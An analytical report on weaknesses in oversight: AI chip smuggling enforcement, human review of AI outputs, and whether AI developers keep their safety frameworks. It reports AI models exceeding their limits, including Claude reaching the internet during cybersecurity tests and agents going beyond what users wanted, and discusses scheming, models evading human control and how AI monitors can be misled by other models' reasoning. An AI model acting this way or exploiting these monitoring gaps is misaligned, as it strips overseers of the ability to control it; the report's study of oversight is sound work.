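Dummy servers can greatly reduce the inspector's chance of detecting fraud. If a dummy replaces every missing server and each dummy passes as real with probability p, a single pick exposes the fraud with probability f(1 − p), and the inspector's overall chance of detecting it is 1 − (1 − f(1 − p))^n. If every dummy passes, that chance is zero, even if the inspector opens every box. If half the servers are missing and the inspector recognizes one dummy in ten, it takes 68 picks to match the chance of detection that five picks gave without dummies.

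Even 68 is optimistic, because the picks are no longer independent. The same people made all the dummies, so an inspector who mistakes one for a real server will probably mistake the others too. A bigger sample does not fix this common-cause failure.

An inspector can detect replicas that do not work by plugging a few in and running a program on them. Such replicas also use no electricity, so comparing a data center's chip imports with its power use could reveal them. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose both, which would let officials make the comparison without visiting. Someone would still have to compare the figures, and a data center could misreport both.

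### Megaspeed

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of a Chinese gaming and cloud firm and committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia's chips. A New York Times investigation in October 2025 alleged that Megaspeed had made chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Megaspeed, which has not been charged with anything, says it complies with all laws.

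In mid-November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments took the rare step of publishing a timeline of their investigation into Megaspeed. Commerce opened the investigation in 2024, after what the departments call proactive monitoring. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, they visited the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments' statement announces no charges and does not mention the Entity List, the government's trade blacklist.

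Adding Megaspeed to that list would have restricted every American supplier, while Nvidia's no-sell list is the company's own decision and covers only its own sales. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia listed the company. Nvidia says Commerce had permitted the shipments.

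If Nvidia is right, one part of Commerce was allowing chips to go to a company that another part was investigating. The people handling shipments and the people handling the investigation may not have been working together, though neither department has explained it. Investigators sometimes let a trade continue so as not to alert the people they are watching, but that seems less likely here because by then they had visited Megaspeed and questioned its chief executive, which left little to conceal.

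In a letter, Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated national security warnings, MeriTalk reports. The joint statement appeared a day or two later. It credits Commerce's investigators and pledges to prosecute any crime they find, but according to its dates, the investigation opened at least four months before the request for Nvidia's records.

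### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential early estimate of chip smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS modeled two routes. In one, small shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in other countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server makers, and pass on part of each order. CNAS chose a plausible range for each unknown, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders, and had a computer draw from those ranges many times. The estimates for 2024 ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand smuggled chips, with a median of about 140,000.

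As a rough check, the researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s. The researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers of smuggled goods have reason to exaggerate.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, covers 2024 and 2025 together and draws on more cases. It counts computing power instead of chips, so one newer B200 counts as more than one H100. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is nearly five times the CNAS figure, mostly because of the extra year and the different unit. For 2024 alone, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips, close to what CNAS found.

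Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted that total for allegations that may be false and scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year and added an allowance for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave 700,000.

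The ranges are wide because the most important numbers are guesses. Epoch AI thinks that investigators and journalists have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips. At 80%, the 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000, and at 10% they would imply 3 million, before any discount for false allegations. The central guess of about 25% comes partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody has measured the rate for chips. The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of dealers in 2025, which may have been anywhere from 20 to 200, by the number of chips each sold in a year, usually between about 200 and 12,000.

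Two cases, Super Micro with about 141,000 known H100-equivalents and Megaspeed with about 111,000, make up roughly 90% of the export-side total. The Megaspeed figure is inferred. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI treats the other 50,000 as possibly diverted. Some may have been in storage or in transit, and the model allows for the possibility that none went to China. If the Megaspeed allegation proved false, the known total would fall by more than a third.

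The final range may also be too narrow. Epoch AI averaged its two estimates, which pulls in the extremes, so its lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either estimate alone. This is justified if the two estimates err independently, but they share some cases and both rely heavily on press reports. It still seems safe to conclude that smuggling has been large, because otherwise CNAS, Epoch AI and several newspapers would all have to be badly wrong. But an official could not tell from these figures whether enforcement had improved since last year.

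### The people who enforce the rules

In June 2025, BIS had 12 export control officers abroad to check on foreign buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress he wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). At home, most field offices had about 10 to 12 agents, a former senior agent said in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement* (2025). These officers and agents enforce controls on many goods besides AI chips, including everything the United States stopped selling to Russia in 2022.

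The administration requested $303 million for BIS for fiscal 2026, and the bureau received $235 million. For 2027 it is asking for $450 million, partly to pay for 290 more agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). CNAS had already made the same argument, and estimated that smugglers had probably made more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget from three reported cases.

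GAO, Congress's auditor, found that BIS funding roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024 and that funded positions rose from 403 to 585. CNAS maintains that the enforcement budget fell in real terms. Both can be true, because GAO's figures cover the whole bureau and are not adjusted for inflation, and recent increases went largely to the Russia controls and to a new office that protects US information technology supply chains.

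BIS has been losing experienced staff, whom money cannot quickly replace. It has shed 101 employees, or 19%, since 2024, according to a Bloomberg analysis cited in Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*. Turnover among the staff who write rules and handle licenses was also close to 20%. Kessler reportedly insists on examining nearly every license application personally. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites more than 20 people familiar with the bureau who said that tight control from the top had slowed its work. They all spoke anonymously and may have grievances, but the staffing figures do not rely on their accounts.

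A slow license office mostly hurts companies that apply for licenses. It also means that one official must check each application closely enough to spot a false customer, while also running a bureau. The November rule will add many more applications, from five countries where sellers previously needed no license, and monthly reports that someone must read for them to be useful.

Leaders at the Commerce Department deny that its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is overwhelmed. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told Congress that penalties had been "anemic" before Trump took office and that officials had been rubber-stamping licenses. The joint statement on Megaspeed reports that penalties have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, and that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations.

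Those are real achievements, and the Super Micro case is probably the most important. But a few very large fines can multiply the total without making the next diversion more likely to fail, and a rise in prosecutions could reflect more enforcement or more smuggling. Jack Burnham, an analyst at FDD, is more pessimistic in CyberScoop's *We’re only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg* (2026). He compares the $122 million that the federal government spent on policing export controls in 2025 with the $2.5 billion at stake in one case. The comparison is slightly unfair, because an agency can deter smugglers without spending as much as they earn.

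### Scarce chips and location checks

Export controls can leave China with far fewer chips even when some are smuggled in. Under Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025 but only about 3% of the world's. China's total, including smuggled chips, would be about 9% of the world's. The smuggled chips would have given China roughly as much computing power as one American developer, xAI, had at the time. These figures leave out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate what those companies can use.

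Smuggling also makes chips more expensive. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and one dealer's $50 million worth of servers sold for $103 million. A Chinese developer that pays double can buy only half as many chips and gets no support from Nvidia. However, CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which suggests they were not desperately scarce. China's small share also has other causes, including its own restrictions on importing the H20 and the enormous sums American companies have spent. The controls probably do hold China back, but nobody can say by how much without knowing how many chips get through.

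CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and that BIS make regular proof a condition of exporting the chip. One method is to have a trusted computer at a known location send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a computer in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers, because the signal has to travel there and back. No part of mainland China is that close to Singapore. The chip would also sign its reply with a secret key so that another machine could not reply in its place.

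Location verification would have defeated the methods that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case, because a dummy server cannot respond to the checks. It would also let an office in Washington check thousands of chips a day without sending anyone abroad. It would not help with chips that smugglers have already moved and that lack the software, and a capable state might extract the keys. It also would not show who is using a chip. A server in Malaysia could accurately report its location every hour while a company in Beijing rents all its computing power.

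People would still have to act on the results. Some chips will stop responding because they have gone to China, and others because they have broken or their owner has changed a firewall. Unless BIS decides in advance how long to wait before calling the owner, and has enough staff to make the calls, missing responses will go uninvestigated. CNAS also suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. The regulator's program has helped to collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Moving thousands of servers takes warehouse workers, truck drivers and accountants, and any of them might know about a diversion long before an inspector arrives.

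## Acting on AI outputs that nobody has checked

The Commerce officer in the Super Micro case did go to look at the servers. People who plan to use AI often promise a similar inspection, in which a person reviews what a model has written, recommended or proposed to do before it takes effect. The reviewer may be an engineer reading code, a doctor considering a diagnosis, or a user clicking "approve".

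Reviewers may have more outputs than they can read, or too little time for each. Some lack the expertise to recognize an error, and others who have it still accept the machine's answer without checking it enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. People who approve the same kind of request dozens of times a day may start approving them out of habit, without reading them. A company with too many outputs can hire more reviewers, but this won't help much if they all trust the machine.

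### How much a team can review

Suppose that AI agents at a company write 2,000 changes to its software each week, and that a careful review of one change takes 15 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours a week. The company has ten engineers who can each spend ten hours a week on reviews, or 100 hours in total. They can spend three minutes on each change, or they can review 400 carefully and accept the other 1,600 unchecked.

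Suppose also that 1% of the changes contain a serious defect, and that a careful reviewer catches 40% of the defects in the changes they review. If N changes have a defect rate d, and the engineers review a share s of them and catch a share c of the defects in that share, then N × d × (1 − s × c) defects get through. With no review, 20 defects get through each week. Carefully reviewing a random fifth of the changes lowers this to 18.4, and doubling the staff to review two fifths lowers it to 16.8. Even if the engineers carefully reviewed every change, 12 would get through.

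Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of such a bottleneck in records of software work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, review times rose, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This is mildly reassuring, because reviewers who approved everything would not request more revisions, but it doesn't show how many defects they missed.

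### Errors in code that looks right

In a laboratory study, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured a figure close to the 40% in the example. They had 36 programmers each use a coding agent on six short tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a defect that the checks did not catch. The researchers had warned the participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

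Participants missed 43 (61%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they were sure would have been little use. Time spent on the task was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defects they found.

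Advanced programmers caught 57% of the hidden defects and beginners caught 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so knowing the programming language seems to have mattered more than knowing the tool.

Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. This suggests that a visible failure makes people more careful, but only very briefly. The evidence is weak because the 11 tasks came from six people, and overall participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

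Other research suggests the problem extends beyond short exercises. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes coding sessions with 14 developers, most of whom said they did not fully trust AI with security. None mentioned security in their first instruction to the AI, and only two noticed unstated security problems without being prompted. *SWE-chat* (2026) analyzes developers' real sessions with coding agents. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer saved to the project. This code introduced security flaws at about 3.8 times the rate of code that people wrote alone. Agents may not account for the whole difference, because people who hand over all the coding may also be working on more rushed projects.

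### Doctors with wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and later found it in medicine. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

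Real AI systems can also explain their answers and cite sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions about skin diseases, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its citations. Across 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

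Worryingly, however, the citations led some physicians to drop correct answers. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the citations supported the AI's answer, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought that a citation did support it, they dropped their correct answer in 15 of 23. The citations weren't randomly assigned, so physicians who already doubted themselves may have been more likely to see support in them. But developers add citations partly so that people can check the answer, and these physicians looked at the citations and were still misled.

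Training may not stop people from acting on unchecked AI outputs. In a trial summarized in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers had planted serious errors in the ChatGPT advice offered to some of the physicians, who did significantly worse than the others.

Some professionals are less easily swayed by AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the AI's incorrect recommendations, but it contrasts this with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied on AI very little. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that only 0.6% of observations showed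 pathologists becoming less accurate after seeing AI advice.

That last figure is a share of all observations, including those in which the AI was right, so it is less reassuring than it looks. Counted the same way, the harmful reversals among Chanda's physicians come to about 3%. Both figures would be low for any accurate AI, even if people followed it blindly. They are the right figures for deciding whether a hospital should use the tool at all. But if a safety plan relies on people to catch the AI's errors, its designers need to know what share of those errors people catch.

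### Approval by habit

Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, though they may often do so because they want something else built rather than because they have spotted a danger.

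In a controlled test commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so an engineer responsible for a real database might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful.

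Anthropic was testing auto mode, an automated check in which a second AI model reviews the agent's commands and blocks the risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more work done when the agent interrupts them less, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

Keeping a human reviewer alongside auto mode would have added almost nothing in this test. The testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode let through, so the two together would have stopped 943 instead of 937. The two layers were not independent, since the testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed.

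Many users had already stopped reviewing commands. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written standing approvals, most of them broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. A company that lists "a person approves each command" among its safeguards should check how many of its engineers have written standing approvals or switched off the requests.

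### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic searched its transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests. Because there were so many transcripts and the company was in a hurry to disclose what it found, it left the first search to an AI agent. That search missed a set of transcripts containing one of the four incidents.

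In the wider search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those and found the four known incidents again, but nothing else as serious.

People could not have read all 9.2 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, that would take about 1.5 million hours, or roughly 850 years of full-time work, and ten minutes is short for a run that may have lasted a day. Anthropic was right to have the AI read them, because otherwise nearly all of them would have gone unread.

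The result's reliability is harder to judge. The search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four incidents make a small test. A search with a 70% chance of detecting each incident would still find all four 24% of the time (0.7^4). Anthropic also knew by then what the four incidents looked like. Planting a few hundred artificial incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds would give a much better estimate of its detection rate.

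Claude was also reading records of Claude, and similar models may have similar blind spots. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, it found that one model's reasoning can mislead another model that reads it. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that AI overseers will share the flaws of the systems they check, and compares these overseers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The post offers no data, but the concern is reasonable.

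*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each with five planted bugs, in which an AI reviewer caught every textbook error. When spotting the bug required knowledge of the particular business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, and the same was true across four models from three families. For one function that estimated rates, the reviewer flagged the wrong thing in all five runs and declared the code correct. Using a different company's model as the checker may therefore help less than hoped, because neither model has information about what the code was supposed to do.

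Anthropic partly addresses this problem in auto mode by showing the checking model the user's requests and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. Anthropic tested auto mode on the three main incidents and found that it would have blocked two.

When an organization delegates checking to an AI, people still have to choose the records it searches and test whether it finds what it should. Anthropic's first search went wrong in the choice of records, which left out some of the company's tests. A person might have noticed the gap by comparing those records with a complete list of tests, which would have taken only hours.

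### Losing the ability to check

People can do this remaining work only if they understand the system they are checking. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer might lose that understanding. The review covered a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers looked for other ways that using the model inside the company could lead to severe harm, and one of these involved no scheming.

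In this scenario, a team begins by giving the AI low-risk work, such as writing tests and documentation. The AI does this well, so the team gives it more freedom, checks it less, and then hands over tasks that senior engineers used to do. Eventually the AI writes most of the new software, or runs much of the research, and the staff no longer understand the result well enough to notice problems or step in. The company's safety systems may no longer suit the software they are supposed to protect. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control and stress that it could happen even if the AI did exactly what its makers intended.

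The process resembles normalization of deviance, because each reduction in checking seems justified by the lack of trouble so far. But the engineers who objected to launching Challenger still understood the seals, whereas a company that had stopped checking AI outputs entirely might have nobody left who knew enough to object. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in 1983, observing that automating a job takes away the practice people need to step in when the automation fails.

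A single bad change can be very costly. The reviewers cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which installed faulty code in 2012. The code sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Developers at Google and Anthropic have handed most of their code writing over to AI. AI generates 75% of new code at Google, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the new code that goes into Anthropic's products. The company's finance chief has put the share at "90%-plus", according to Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*.

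These figures are rough. Thubron warns that companies count different things, such as new code or code that AI only helped with. Anthropic's chief executive had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that the company's average was nearer 50%.

These figures also measure who writes the code, not who understands it. Jacobs reports in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* that Google's engineers review the code AI generates. If they review it well, they may understand it nearly as well as if they had written it. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the company, and they described what could happen without strong oversight, not what they had seen. The evidence that engineers are losing their skills is still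 mostly anecdotal. For example, one person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding was "getting rusty".

Company incentives may encourage engineers to use AI-written code without checking it. Jacobs reports that Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases. Meta wanted 65% of engineers on some teams to use AI for more than three quarters of their code in the first half of 2026, and an engineer can meet such a target without understanding any of the code.

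### Court filings and military targets

In 2023, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a client's claim against the airline Avianca, and it produced several fake court cases. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. A colleague then signed a filing that cited the cases, without having read them. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

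Lawyers have kept making this mistake, including at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in the United States. One bad filing doesn't show how many errors the firm's lawyers have caught, so Futurium goes much too far in treating it as conclusive proof that no human review can work. Checking citations was a sound safeguard, and the lawyers in these cases could have carried it out but didn't. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute, and lawyers were already responsible for what they filed.

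In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to check AI outputs, but nobody plays that role when an army chooses its targets. In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, Palantir's Maven, a targeting system that uses AI, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

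Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

All of these statements could be true. If the records still showed the site as a military one, software could have processed them correctly and still proposed a school as a target. A human could have made the final decision by checking the proposal against the same outdated records, which would have confirmed the error. The pace of the strikes also does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would have less than a minute and a half for each, but 50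 people would have more than an hour, and planners may have chosen many of the targets long before. Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone relied too much on AI in Minab.

### Sampling, tiers, automatic checks and delay

An organization that cannot review everything can check a random sample. Sampling is a good way to estimate how often the AI makes mistakes but a poor way to prevent them, as the company in the example found when it reviewed a fifth of its changes. It is even weaker against rare disasters. If reviewers read 3,000 random transcripts and find nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is bad. Among 9.2 million transcripts, up to about 9,200 could still be bad.

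Reviewers can catch more errors in the same hours if they sort outputs by risk. If the company's engineers could pick a fifth of the changes to review that contained three quarters of the defects, they would catch six defects a week instead of 1.6. Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting AI take low-risk actions by itself, having a person confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence in view, and verifying high-risk ones through an independent channel.

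The sorting then becomes a safeguard that people can get wrong. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude edit files inside a project without any check, because the user can review the edits later and undo them. That makes sense for a website, but if the project is a developer's own monitoring software, the same edit is among the riskiest things an AI could do, and the user may never review it.

Fatigue does not affect automatic checks, and auto mode blocked as many commands late in a session as early on. But an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. This is good advice only if those people see few other requests, because someone who has already approved 50 requests that day is unlikely to pay attention to the next one.

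Better information can also make reviewers more alert. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with AI advice, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also saw a traffic-light rating of each piece of advice, based on how accurate three other AI models judged it to be, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing the results of their earlier work, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Airports already give this kind of feedback by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and telling screeners which ones they missed. A developer could do the same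 for code reviewers by planting defects in code.

Slowing down lets the fewest defects through in this calculation, but it is the hardest measure to persuade companies to adopt. If the company let its agents write only the 400 changes a week that its engineers can review carefully, 2.4 defects would get through instead of 18.4, mostly because the agents would introduce fewer defects. The company would also lose 1,600 changes a week, which few companies would accept for their ordinary products. A developer could more easily accept such a limit for the small part of its code that runs its monitors, access controls and test environments. Armies could be selective too. A moving missile launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a strike on a building can often wait until someone has looked at a recent photograph.

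## Do developers do what their safety plans say?

Most limits that might keep a powerful model under control are ones that developers promise to impose on themselves. Twelve developers have published such promises in safety frameworks. A developer can word its framework so loosely that nobody could tell whether the developer had broken it. It can also make a clear promise and fail to carry it out, or keep the promise until doing so becomes expensive and then rewrite it.

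### From threshold to halt

A typical framework starts with a dangerous capability. Anthropic's current framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), names the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon. The developer tests new models for the capability. If a model has it, the developer must have certain safeguards working, such as filters on the model's answers and stronger protection for its weights. Until they are ready, the developer holds the model back or stops developing it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting in each of the early frameworks it compared.

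Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Someone then has to decide whether the result crosses the threshold, which can be hard even for an honest judge. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, as well as a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. People could argue for months about whether such a doubling had happened and what caused it. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

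### Vague promises

The nonprofit SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that the scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The median was 16% for identifying risks, 17% for analyzing them, 21% for treating them and 20% for governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

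Even if no young industry could meet the standards of nuclear power, AI developers could do much better without inventing anything new. SaferAI calculated that a developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% in governance, which includes deciding who has authority over whom, but only 39% in analyzing risks, where even the best existing practices are weaker.

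Much of the weakness is in the wording. Many developers write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", so they could decide not to pause without breaking their commitment. Developers often leave unclear who would make the final decision. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors.

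SaferAI graded documents and gave credit for the presence of a commitment, not its quality. A careless company with a detailed document would therefore score higher than a careful company with a thin one. The scores are still useful for judging how often an outsider could catch a developer breaking its commitments, which for most developers is seldom.

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organization that promotes safe practices in AI development, examined what developers would do if they found a model trying to evade human control. It expects a containment plan to say which permissions staff would revoke, who could keep working with the model, and when staff would shut it down. Guidelight assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on six practices and found little evidence that they had protocols ready for an emergency. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, according to Assodigitale's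 *Studio* (2026). Anthropic and Meta scored lowest on whether they had published a containment plan.

Guidelight used only public evidence, so a low score may reflect secrecy. Inc. Russia reports that Google said the assessment did not capture all its safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model or taking it offline and had used it. Guidelight gave OpenAI credit for having repeatedly stopped work after safety incidents, although it could find no formal plan for the next one. A company that has never had an incident could not earn credit in this way.

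Developers also have a legal reason to be vague. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company could face claims of deceptive advertising if it publishes very specific commitments and then misses them. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, adds to this incentive by requiring large developers to publish a framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. If a developer promises to shut down a misbehaving model within an hour and takes nine days, the violation is easier to prove than if it had promised only "appropriate measures." A law can avoid rewarding vagueness if it also sets out what a framework must contain, as the European Union's code of practice does for developers that sign it.

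### Promises kept and missed

Late documents are the easiest broken promises to find, because anyone can see the date. Developers usually publish a model card or system card, which is a report on a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published the card about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that the first release was experimental. Sixty British lawmakers later accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, promised a revised one within three months, and delivered it in August.

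These delays may have done no harm, but the excuses matter. Google and OpenAI each avoided a duty by deciding for themselves that the release was of a kind the duty did not cover.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed four shortfalls. It had finished a round of tests three days late, and had changed some test tasks without the policy update that its rules arguably required. It had also left out some basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, and in one area it had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. Either of the last two shortfalls could let a dangerous capability go unnoticed, though Anthropic judged the risk minimal in all four cases.

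Few companies publish such a list, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. One of its remedies was to test every six months instead of every three, so that teams would not have to rush. That reason is sensible, but the longer interval could also improve Anthropic's record without its staff becoming any more punctual.

Some developers have also done more than their frameworks required. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for its new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that it did. It later promised reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the research threshold, and published one for Opus 4.6.

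But the ASL-3 decision also shows that announcing safeguards doesn't guarantee they are fully in place. The filters against biological weapons, a central part of the new safeguards, were off on the contractors' platforms for about eleven months afterwards. Nobody at the company appears to have lied. The company believed it was keeping its promise, so managers asked whether they had complied would have mistakenly said yes.

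Safeguards for a company's own staff may be weaker still. In *We can't trust them completely*, Gioino (2026) reports Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan and Manning have written a paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, so their view is worth considering, but the remark is too general to show which safeguards were missing or whether anyone had promised them.

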